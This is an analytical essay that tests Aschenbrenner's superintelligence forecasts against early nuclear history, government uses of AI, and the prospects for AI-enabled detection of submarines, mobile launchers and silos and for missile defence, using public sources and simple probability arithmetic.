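The boldest attempt at stability came in March 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, when a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan for international control of nuclear energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, wrote most of it. The committee wanted an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee nuclear plants, inspect countries for hidden nuclear work and license peaceful uses. Its staff would also have to do advanced research, because inspectors who only enforced rules might not recognise a new danger.

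Summerscales cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's view that Oppenheimer wanted a way to control nuclear weapons that didn't depend on secrecy. Knowledge of how to make a bomb was bound to spread, but making one also required uranium. If the authority controlled the uranium, governments could publish the science.

President Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. He chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it much tougher. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto them. The United States would start destroying its weapons only after the system was in place. Baruch presented this version on 14 June 1946. On 1 July the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini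 Atoll in the Pacific, which is unlikely to have helped the negotiations.

The Soviet counterproposal, the Gromyko Plan, reversed the order, with disarmament first and controls later. Each government was asking the other to take the larger risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb, and Gromyko's required the Americans to scrap their bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. The Soviets did have a secret programme, which was using information that spies had taken from Los Alamos. The talks reached stalemate, and the UN commission dissolved in 1949.

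Historians disagree about how much of this was Baruch's fault. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal version and rejected Baruch's immediately. But the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that a gentler offer might also have failed. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* adds that the Soviets put atomic energy last on the long agenda for the foreign ministers' meeting in Moscow in December 1945. That might have been a bargaining tactic, but it does not suggest that they were eager for a deal.

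Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He put much of the blame on Soviet non-cooperation, but he also criticised American politicians for calling for openness while keeping secrets, and for working through UN committees instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode for lessons about AI. By Summerscales's account, they concluded that states put their own security ahead of cooperation and that secrecy can backfire by increasing mistrust.

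The plan is the best evidence from the history of nuclear weapons for Aschenbrenner's forecast, since the United States tried almost at once to prevent an arms race. It also shows how a leading state may understand stability. Truman wanted a safer world, but he wanted the United States to keep its bombs until he was sure of achieving it.

### Why the United States did not attack

The other way to keep the monopoly was preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. In early 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country outside a firm alliance have atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leader of the campaign for nuclear disarmament, argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international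 control. Both assumed that a war would be much less terrible if it came before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

Truman rejected preventive war. In September 1950, after his navy secretary had publicly suggested going to war to compel peace, he called it "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries". NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, argued against it because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and because the attack probably would not work.

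The second reason was strong. The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not by itself bring surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. American intelligence also knew too little about Soviet nuclear sites to be sure of hitting them all.

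American leaders had both moral and military reasons for restraint, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more. This makes it harder to predict how a state with superintelligence would behave. Their successors might show the same restraint if the reasons were mainly moral. But if American leaders held back because they could not win easily, their restraint is much less reassuring, since Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make victory easy.

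The monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan. An American weather aircraft detected radioactive dust a few days later. On 20 September the evidence had not yet reached all the analysts, and the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test on 23 September. The government's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed building a hydrogen bomb in response, but in January 1950 Truman ordered work on it to continue.

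### How late non-proliferation came

Non-proliferation means keeping weapons, or the means to make them, from spreading to more states and groups. Apart from the uranium scheme and the Baruch Plan, most of the steps towards it came after the monopoly had gone:

| Year | First nuclear test by | Step towards non-proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | | Baruch Plan, which failed |
| 1949 | Soviet Union | |
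| 1952 | Britain | |
| 1953 | | Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech |
| 1957 | | International Atomic Energy Agency founded |
| 1960 | France | |
| 1964 | China | |
| 1968 | | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature |
| 1970 | | NPT in force |

Under Atoms for Peace, the United States shared some of its knowledge of reactors with countries that promised not to build weapons. It had kept this technology under tight control until then because a reactor that generates power can also make plutonium. Aschenbrenner is therefore right that civilian uses had to wait, but they did not wait for the world to become stable. Eisenhower made his offer in December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. The arms race was speeding up, and the United States no longer had a monopoly to protect.

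The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a modest version of what Oppenheimer had wanted. It could inspect and advise but did not own the world's nuclear materials. Summerscales says the Soviets resisted intrusive Western inspections for decades, and that the deadlock eased as satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling let countries check on one another from a distance.

Atoms for Peace also helped some countries towards the bomb. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan. India is the clearest case, because the plutonium for its 1974 test came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, with heavy water from the United States. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested before 1967. That includes France but not India or Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty, so Summerscales is wrong that it legitimised all three programmes.

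In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposes a similar bargain for superintelligence, modelled on Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the NPT. Countries would share in its benefits if they gave up their own projects and agreed to limits on dual-use applications. The NPT came into force 25 years after Hiroshima, by which time five countries had tested nuclear weapons. On his timetable, the volatile period after superintelligence would last only a few years.

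### Did it go well?

"Nukes went really well," Aschenbrenner told Patel. He said the United States led the way and built an order that had a few nuclear powers, a deal on civilian nuclear technology, and safety rules that it enforced on everyone else.

The number of nuclear states supports his view. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

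*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes the early Cold War as a time of "harrowing close calls and a great degree of luck". Schneider's *Nukes and AI* discusses Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*, a history of accidents with American nuclear weapons and of the struggle over who could fire them. In one of the best-known accidents, a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina in January 1961. One of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a single switch prevented the explosion.

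Patel made the statistical version of this objection. Some people reason that 80 years without nuclear war mean that the risk is low, he said, but it could have been high all along. Suppose there was a 1% chance of nuclear war every year, and that the years were independent. The chance of getting through 80 years would be

$$0.99^{80} \approx 0.45$$

or nearly even. The peaceful outcome is therefore quite compatible with a level of danger that no sensible government would choose.

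Aschenbrenner acknowledges the danger. He said it was "kind of insane" that the American threats of nuclear war over West Berlin had turned out well. But if that outcome depended heavily on luck, repeating the same policies would not reliably produce it. The history is better evidence for his gloomier claim that great powers pursue the military uses of a new technology whatever its inventors want.

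### What governments have done with AI so far

Governments were also quick to use AI in war. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, said the Pentagon had used AI in recent operations, most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning against Iran. That could mean anything from summarising reports to suggesting targets, which are very different uses. Scharre and Depp also said that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat", although work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The United States has promised since 2022 to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Schneider's guests count a similar 2024 statement with China as a diplomatic win.

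Far more people at the Pentagon probably use AI for office work. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chatbots, beginning with Google's Gemini, to about three million military, civilian and contractor staff. They can use it to research a subject, draft and format documents, or analyse images. These uses have little to do with world stability and are roughly the same as those at any large employer at the time.

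Some early government work with AI was on non-proliferation. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* mentioned in August 2025 that Anthropic was working with US national nuclear laboratories. That month Anthropic said it had built a filter for its chatbot with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, to tell worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The government had the secret knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous question. Their collaboration began in 2024, so this was among the earliest government work with frontier models. It was also narrow, because a filter stops one company's product from helping a would-be bomb-maker but does nothing about a country that already has trained physicists or uses another model.

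A company, Anthropic, started Project Glasswing to defend infrastructure. In April 2026 it held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because the model was so good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Superintelligence might also write the repairs, but somebody would still have to test them and install them on machines that hospitals and power companies can't easily switch off.

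### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The closest match to Aschenbrenner's forecast became public on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers, and the companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when, and they are keeping their methods secret.

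VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that, in private conversations since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China would steal it.

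The government also moved to protect its own systems. On 2 December, the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which include military command and control, to speed up their move to the new post-quantum standards, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. MeriTalk connected this warning to an Anthropic paper of 30 November about possible attacks on those standards. OpenAI and Anthropic say the paper is unrelated to the weaknesses they found, and that the government's announcement referred to those weaknesses. Both companies have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

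The government learned of a dangerous new capability, tried to stop it spreading to a rival, and started hardening important systems. This closely matches what Aschenbrenner predicted, though on a small scale. The NSA would also have an obvious interest in using the weaknesses to read foreign messages, but there is no public evidence about whether it has. The same discovery could serve both defence and espionage, so it is hard to say that either came first.

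The request for a pause was less successful. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), said the joint statement appeared to show that testing was continuing. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Bush and Conant held much the same view of nuclear physics in 1944, and they were right. But the companies have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

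VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He called this something like "a secret regulatory regime". His sources are unnamed, but if they are right, the government has more control over the leading companies than the voluntary accord of September 2026 suggests. Even so, blocking a model's release gives the government much less control than deciding what the company's computers work on.

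### Who started each use

Sorting these uses by purpose gives a mixed picture, with an interesting difference in who took the initiative:

| Use of AI, or response to it | Purpose | Who took the initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and planning against Iran | War-fighting | Government |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Government |
| Project Glasswing | Defence of infrastructure | Company |
| Faster move to new cryptography | Defence of infrastructure | Companies found the weaknesses; government issued the call |
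| Filter for nuclear questions | Non-proliferation | Company and government together |
| Request to pause cryptography research | Non-proliferation | Government |

The Pentagon's own projects were mostly about fighting and paperwork, while companies started or took part in most of the defensive work. Six cases are too few to show much. Companies also like to publicise defensive projects, while governments keep their offensive ones secret, so the table probably understates the share of war-fighting and espionage. The record is almost entirely American, and China's would be harder to compile.

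Governments have struggled to use AI well. The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often named adoption as the decisive factor in military AI. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared the armed forces to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. A government that struggles to adopt chatbots might also be slow to use superintelligence, including to stabilise world politics, though superintelligence could presumably help with the administrative work of adoption.

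Governments have also been able to avoid choosing between these uses of AI. In 1946 the United States had only nine atomic bombs, and each could be used only once. An AI model can draft memos for one office while copies of it look for software flaws elsewhere, so today's uses compete only when computing power runs short. Superintelligence might need so much computing power that officials would have to decide whether to begin with defences, weapons or medicine, but nothing since 2024 has forced them to make that decision.

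## Could AI find and destroy hidden nuclear forces?

Aschenbrenner's claim that a two-year lead would be enough to find and destroy a rival's hidden forces is the extreme version of an older argument. Specialists in nuclear forces have debated a milder version for about twenty years, in which hidden forces become more vulnerable mainly because of better sensors and more accurate missiles.

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that secure retaliation is becoming harder to maintain. They argued that accurate missiles were making hardened silos less protective, modern sensors were making forces harder to hide, and arms reductions had left fewer targets to hit. Gottemoeller (2021), who led the American team that negotiated New START, also argues that sensors everywhere, and computers that can analyse all their data,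 let adversaries reliably detect retaliatory forces, perhaps even moving ones. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that the same technologies could help a state deceive its enemies and maintain communication with its own forces.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker has a probability $p$ of destroying each of $n$ launchers, whether these are silos, vehicles or submarines, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Then

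$$P(\text{all destroyed}) = p^n \qquad \text{average number surviving} = n(1-p)$$

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all | Average number surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99 | 5% | 3 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 74% | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

An attacker that wanted a 90% chance of destroying all 300 launchers could fail no more than about once in 2,850 attempts. Few military systems are that reliable. Small arsenals such as North Korea's are much more vulnerable.

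In practice the attempts would not be independent. One software error could misdirect every missile, and one good type of decoy could fool every satellite. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the attacker's system works as designed and destroys each of 300 launchers with probability 0.999. In the other 5% of cases, the defender has a trick the attacker doesn't know about, which cuts the probability to about 0.82. The average probability per launcher is still 0.99. But the chance of destroying all 300 is now about 70%, compared with 5% if the attempts were independent. There is also a 5% chance that around 54 launchers survive, which would almost never happen with independent attempts. A shared weakness can therefore make both a perfect strike and a disastrous one much more likely. The attacker would also struggle to estimate the chance of such a trick, because a sensible defender saves its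 best tricks for a war.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described two schools of thought on the value of destroying most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. The other school, whose view has long been US government policy, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a state should target its rival's weapons to limit the damage. On this second view, AI could matter a great deal even if it never allowed a state to destroy all of its rival's weapons.

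The type of launcher that survives also matters. Three surviving trucks might carry three warheads in total, while a single submarine can carry up to 200, according to Winter-Levy.

### Submarines

A missile submarine is about 170 metres long and 13 metres wide. American ones can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Even if they kept to the top 300 metres of just 10 million square kilometres, an enemy would have to search three million cubic kilometres of water. Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies mainly listen for submarines.

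*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of how hard it is to find submarines. It cites a Chinese naval study of how far away American equipment could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, which is 250 km wide and lies between Taiwan and Japan's main islands. A listening array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km and a fast one at up to 49 km. A much larger array fixed to the seabed would detect the slow one at somewhere between 5 and 63 km. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can also vary a hundredfold between winter and summer. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either having detected the other.

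To show the scale of the problem, Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines hunting five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. He makes the hunt unrealistically easy. Each target stays in its own area of 600,000 km², the Americans know the boundaries, two hunters search each area, and nobody tries to stop them. Each hunter travels at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 km on either side, so the pair cover 400 km² an hour and the whole area in about 63 days. If the target stood still, they would be certain to find it by then. But a moving target can wander into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it after time $t$ is roughly

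$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/T}$$

where $T$ is the 63 days. Reaching 95% for one submarine takes about 180 days, by which time the chance of having found all five is 77%. After 60 days it is only about 10%.

Doubling the detection range would be a remarkable achievement, but it would only halve these times, leaving a search of three months. To have a 95% chance of finding all five submarines within a day, the hunters would have to search nearly 300 times faster. Longer range, more hunters or both could make that possible, but better software alone seems very unlikely to.

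In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies most often expected to expose submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, would improve detection. He considers the improvement incremental and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

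#### Combining weak signals

The more ambitious idea is to combine many sensors, none of which could find a submarine alone. If 10 million km² of ocean were divided into 100,000 squares, a sensor that gave a false alarm in one square out of every thousand would report about 100 submarines that weren't there each time it checked the whole area. A second kind of sensor with the same error rate could be added, and only the squares where both reported something would count. If their errors were unrelated, both would give a false alarm in the same square only once in a million squares, or about once in every ten checks of the whole area.

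This is why combining sensors, or "fusion", is attractive. But requiring two sensors to agree also makes the system miss more real submarines. If each sensor independently detects a submarine half the time, both do so only a quarter of the time. AI could improve the algorithms that reduce this loss by weighing faint signals and tracking them over time. But averaging out noise takes time. Detecting a signal a tenth as strong takes about a hundred times as many independent measurements, and the submarine keeps moving while the sensors collect them.

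Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that when false alarms become dense enough, tracking algorithms can lose their targets even with unlimited computing power. A superintelligence with the same data would face the same limit. It might invent a sensor that produced better data, but nobody can calculate the odds of that in advance.

#### Other ways to detect a submarine

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance and is detectable only up to about 1 km away. Some developers of quantum sensors claim a range of 6 km. That would require about 216 times the sensitivity, and a decoy with a similar magnetic field would easily fool such a sensitive instrument.

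Satellites can cover much more ocean. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a satellite collects along its path into a detailed picture. It works at night and through cloud, and can sometimes detect the faint wake that a submerged submarine leaves on the surface. Lidar uses pulses of laser light, which penetrate clear water. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, June 2026) argues that large constellations of both kinds of satellite could expose submarines in large numbers, because lidar can detect them down to about 200 metres.

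Stefanick's evidence is stronger. The chance of detecting a wake falls sharply when the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is strong, and a captain can choose to go slowly and deep. Clouds block lidar, and they cover the Taiwan Strait 50–80% of the time. Even Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only for a time and that underwater drones would have to do the continuous tracking.

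Tracking nuclear submarines with small drones would take very large numbers of them, because a small drone cannot follow a submarine for months and would have to hand over to another wherever the submarine went. If drones could signal to one another over 10 km, covering 10 million km² would take about 100,000 of them on station, plus more in transit and under repair. If they could signal over only 5 km, it would take 400,000. Stefanick considers even 10 km generous, because a signal loud enough to carry that far would probably alert the submarine.

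#### Protected waters

Missile submarines have been vulnerable before. For a time during the Cold War, the United States was good at tracking Soviet ones because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". The Soviet Union was slow to respond.

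The Soviet Union eventually responded by making its submarines quieter and keeping them in defended seas near home, known as bastions. Russia and China both use bastions today. Their newer submarines are much quieter than the old Soviet ones, though the public evidence on China's is patchy. An American submarine hunting in a bastion also risks being detected itself. If the defender's sensors find intruders three times as fast as the intruder finds missile submarines, the defender has a 75% chance of making the first detection. A missile submarine can also lead a pursuer past sensors on the seabed.

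Decoys are cheap by comparison. Playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker may be enough to waste a hunter's time, and Russia has advertised a drone with a range of 1,400 km that imitates a submarine. AI could make these decoys more convincing. It could also improve the defender's sonar more than the hunter's, because the defender's sensors can stay in one place for years and collect far more data about the local noise.

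Asia Times reported a prediction by the electronics professor David Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, exposing submarines to detection. It also described Chinese articles about a detection system that would cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, replied that such detection would take layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each submarine sounds. Even if the 5% figure were right, an attacker facing ten submarines at sea would have only a 60% chance of destroying them all.

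### Mobile launchers

A truck carrying a missile is much easier to detect than a submarine, but it can travel a long way between one satellite photograph and the next. At 40 km/h, a launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 km² after an hour. In general the area is

$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

where $v$ is the launcher's speed and $t$ the time since the last sighting. Roads and terrain rule out most of the circle, and a heavy vehicle cannot drive everywhere. Still, time matters enormously, because the area grows with its square. A satellite that looked every ten minutes would reduce the circle to about 140 km², and one that looked every minute would reduce it to 1.4 km².

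Photographing a road frequently requires many satellites. If one satellite passed over the road every twelve hours, it would take 72 of them, evenly spaced, to photograph it every ten minutes, and 720 to photograph it every minute. The real numbers would be higher, since a satellite cannot photograph everything it passes over. Companies already operate constellations of thousands of communications satellites, so a constellation this large is physically possible, and the limit is its cost.

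The missile's flight adds to the delay. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time a launcher could drive 20 km in any direction, so even an attacker who knew its exact position when the missile was fired would have to cover a circle of roughly 1,250 km². If one warhead could wreck a launcher within 3 km, that would take about 45 warheads, and a state with 100 moving launchers would be safe from any existing arsenal. With a ten-minute flight, five warheads per launcher might be enough. Drones waiting near the launchers, as Aschenbrenner imagines, would remove most of the delay, but the attacker would first have to get hundreds of them deep into Russia or China undetected.

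AI would help mainly by analysing surveillance images. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can examine. China parades its mobile launchers through Beijing, so anyone can use images of them to train an AI to recognise them. AI could also learn how crews behave and predict which tunnel a launcher will use next, which might shrink the search area by orders of magnitude. AI does this kind of analysis well, and mobile launchers seem to be the hidden force it is most likely to expose.

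The defender's best countermeasures are simple. A fine enough metal mesh over a stretch of road would block radar, so a satellite could not tell where under it the launcher had stopped. Crews can move in short bursts while no satellite is overhead. A launcher that went twice as fast would have four times the area to hide in. In a crisis, the defender could blind or destroy some satellites, although its enemy might reasonably take that as the start of a war.

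Decoys could make an attacker waste warheads or hesitate. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and the attacker's AI recognises 99% of the real launchers but mistakes 5% of the decoys for real ones. The attacker would then target, on average, 99 launchers and 45 decoys. It could have enough warheads to spare for the decoys, but there would be about a 63% chance that the AI had dismissed at least one real launcher as a decoy.

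All of this assumes that the launchers have left their bases. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime, where they are as easy to find as silos. He therefore thinks a disarming strike would be most feasible without a preceding crisis. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before its victim could fire. This is the weakest point in the reassuring case, because Winter-Levy and Lalwani's countermeasures work for a state that has dispersed its forces, and a state that expects no attack has less reason to accept the cost and risk of dispersing them.

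### Silos

Nobody needs AI to find a silo. Whether a warhead destroys one depends mostly on accuracy. A standard approximation is

$$p = 1 - 0.5^{(r/a)^2}$$

where $r$ is the distance at which the explosion would destroy the silo and $a$ is the radius of the circle in which half the warheads land. Take an $r$ of 200 metres. If $a$ is also 200 metres, the warhead has a 50% chance. At 100 metres the chance is 94%, and at 50 metres it is more than 99.99%.

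Because $r$ grows only with the cube root of the explosive power, a warhead that is twice as accurate can be an eighth as powerful and just as likely to destroy its target. Cold War planners expected fallout from an attack on missile silos to kill millions of people. Lieber and Press concluded that much smaller and more accurate warheads might produce very little fallout, and Pimpale cites an estimate in the tens of thousands of deaths. A leader who would refuse to kill millions might consider such an attack.

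Once accuracy is this good, missile reliability becomes the limit. If one missile in ten fails, a single warhead has at most a 90% chance of destroying a silo, and two warheads on separate missiles have at most a 99% chance. At 99% per silo, the chance of destroying all 300 silos is the 5% shown in the table above.

The defender could also launch its silo missiles during the half hour an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, leaving the silos empty. Submarine missiles on a low, flat path could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, which Pimpale thinks is less time than leaders would need to assess the warning and order a launch. But China's silo field near Hami, in Xinjiang, is about 2,000 km from the nearest sea, so a ten-minute attack on it would have to start in shallow waters that China guards closely. Pimpale also considers hiding warheads in orbit inside a satellite disguised as a data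 centre, but this would break the Outer Space Treaty, and one well-placed spy could ruin the plan.

AI could improve guidance and coordinate the timing of an attack on hundreds of targets. Timing would still be difficult, because the first strike would warn the crews of all the other targets.

### What a large lead in AI could change

| Target | What AI could improve | What would still limit an attacker |
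|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Sonar analysis, fusion of signals, drone navigation | Faint signals, false alarms, the size of the ocean, drones' range and noise |
| Mobile launchers | Recognition in images, prediction of movements | Number of satellites, missile flight time, netting and decoys |
| Silos | Guidance, planning and timing | Missile reliability, early warning |

Some of these limits are physical and others are financial. Pimpale focuses on the financial ones. He argues that deterrence has survived because a disarming strike would be prohibitively expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s. Whether a strike is affordable depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with the cost to the other side of cancelling it out. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the defender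 of a retaliatory force can add missiles for a tenth of what the attacker must spend to stop them. If only the attacker has the AI, and the cost of stopping a missile falls to $100,000, the attacker has the tenfold advantage instead.

Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller saving. He examined the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research takes 28% to 48% of spending, administration and sales about 21% to 22%, and making and launching the products 31% to 51%. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of making and launching the products would also have to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks much of this could come from cheaper components. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts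 may cost only a few thousand, because the maker must recover its research and testing costs from a few sales. Such savings are plausible for satellites, but less so for a drone that has to survive for months in salt water, where materials and maintenance matter more.

Cheaper equipment would most weaken Stefanick's argument that a fleet of 100,000 tracking drones is impractical. A country that could build them for a tenth of today's price might find the fleet practical. But the submarine could still hear the drones' signals, and a defender with even second-rate AI could use it to make cheaper decoys.

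Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI imagine a more dramatic scenario, in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so the following decade brings a century of ordinary progress. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, which are meant to serve for decades. In this scenario, before the last submarine first went on patrol, sensing would be fifty years ahead of what planners would have expected by the time it retired.

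This is a thought experiment, and it leaves open what a century of research would discover. Sonar has improved for decades, but according to Stefanick, the distance at which navies can hear submarines seems to be shrinking because submarines have become quieter at a faster rate. AI could also speed up work on making submarines quieter. The example is still worrying because a navy can install new software in a week but keeps its hulls for decades. A Columbia-class submarine could carry better decoys in 2040, but its shape and much of its machinery would date from before the breakthrough.

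Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive because the defender can respond to each new method of finding or destroying its forces, often with simple technology, and the attacker must defeat every response at once. They agree that speed could change this conclusion. If an attacker's AI improved faster than its rivals could adapt, there might be a dangerous period before they caught up. But they think governments would slow the attacker down, because testing new systems and rewriting plans takes time even when the invention is quick. They also cite Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, who argues that some of these problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI.

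Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. The two-year lead Aschenbrenner hopes for is at the bottom of that range. Pimpale does not assume superintelligence, which might be quicker, but he also warns that physical experiments would eventually limit even an infinitely capable AI.

Winter-Levy stresses that an attacker could not rehearse the strike. It could, however, test part of the system. A navy that thinks it is tracking every enemy submarine can check its records whenever one returns to port, as the Americans presumably did in the Cold War. After several years of correct predictions, it might feel quite confident. But it could not test whether the tracking would survive the jamming, decoys and changes of routine that the enemy was saving for a war.

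### The effects of believing that AI can do it

A state's leaders may fear that their nuclear forces are vulnerable even when they are safe. They could see a rival deploy tens of thousands of drones or a new constellation of radar satellites, and would have years to prepare, but they could not see an improvement in the software that analyses existing pictures. Winter-Levy points out that such a breakthrough might go unnoticed, which gives the attacker an opportunity. A government could also never be sure that its rival had not made one. American officials, for example, would have trouble proving that they could not find China's launchers.

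Pimpale expects frightened governments to build more weapons, prepare to launch on warning, threaten one another's satellites and perhaps attack the AI and chip industries behind the danger. They could do all of this even if the technology didn't work. Gottemoeller likewise warns that losing secure retaliatory forces could create pressure to escalate.

Even sensible precautions can cause accidents. A crew that drives its launcher faster is more likely to crash it. Submarines that avoid using their radios are harder to find but also harder to call back. If leaders fear that an attack could cut them off from their forces, they may let junior commanders decide when to fire, which makes retaliation more certain but also makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

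Some precautions are more dangerous than others. Decoys, netting and quieter submarines make a force harder to destroy, so leaders can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Launching on warning is more dangerous because they must decide before they know whether the alarm is real. Unfortunately, it is also the quickest precaution to adopt, at least for a state that already has the sensors, because it mainly requires new orders rather than new equipment.

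## Could missile defence or cyberattack stop retaliation?

An attacker that destroys most of a rival's launchers in a first strike still faces the rest. It could try to shoot down the missiles they fire or stop the launch order from reaching them.

### How interception works

An intercontinental missile spends three to five minutes climbing on its engines (the boost phase), 20 to 30 minutes coasting through space (the midcourse phase) and less than a minute falling through the atmosphere (the terminal phase). The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines the prospects for defence in each phase against an attack by one or ten North Korean missiles. It leaves out Russian and Chinese missiles, which would be harder to stop.

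In the boost phase the missile is large, its exhaust is bright and it has not yet released its warheads, but it is hard to reach in time. An interceptor on land, a ship or an aircraft usually has to launch within about 500 km of the collision point, less than a minute after sensors detect the missile's launch. North Korea's Hwasong-18 burns its solid fuel for only about 170 seconds. For some of the missile's possible launch sites, the physicists found no usable base from which an interceptor flying at 5 km/s could reach it early enough to protect Boston. Interceptors in orbit could get closer, but each spends nearly all its time over other parts of the world, so many are needed. The physicists calculated that defending against a single Hwasong-18 would take at least 1,600 of them, and defending against ten launched together would take about 16,000.

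The defender has more time in the midcourse phase, but must tell warheads from decoys. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so one missile can release many cheap decoys. The enemy can also hide the warhead inside a balloon or blind the defender's radars with a nuclear explosion in space.

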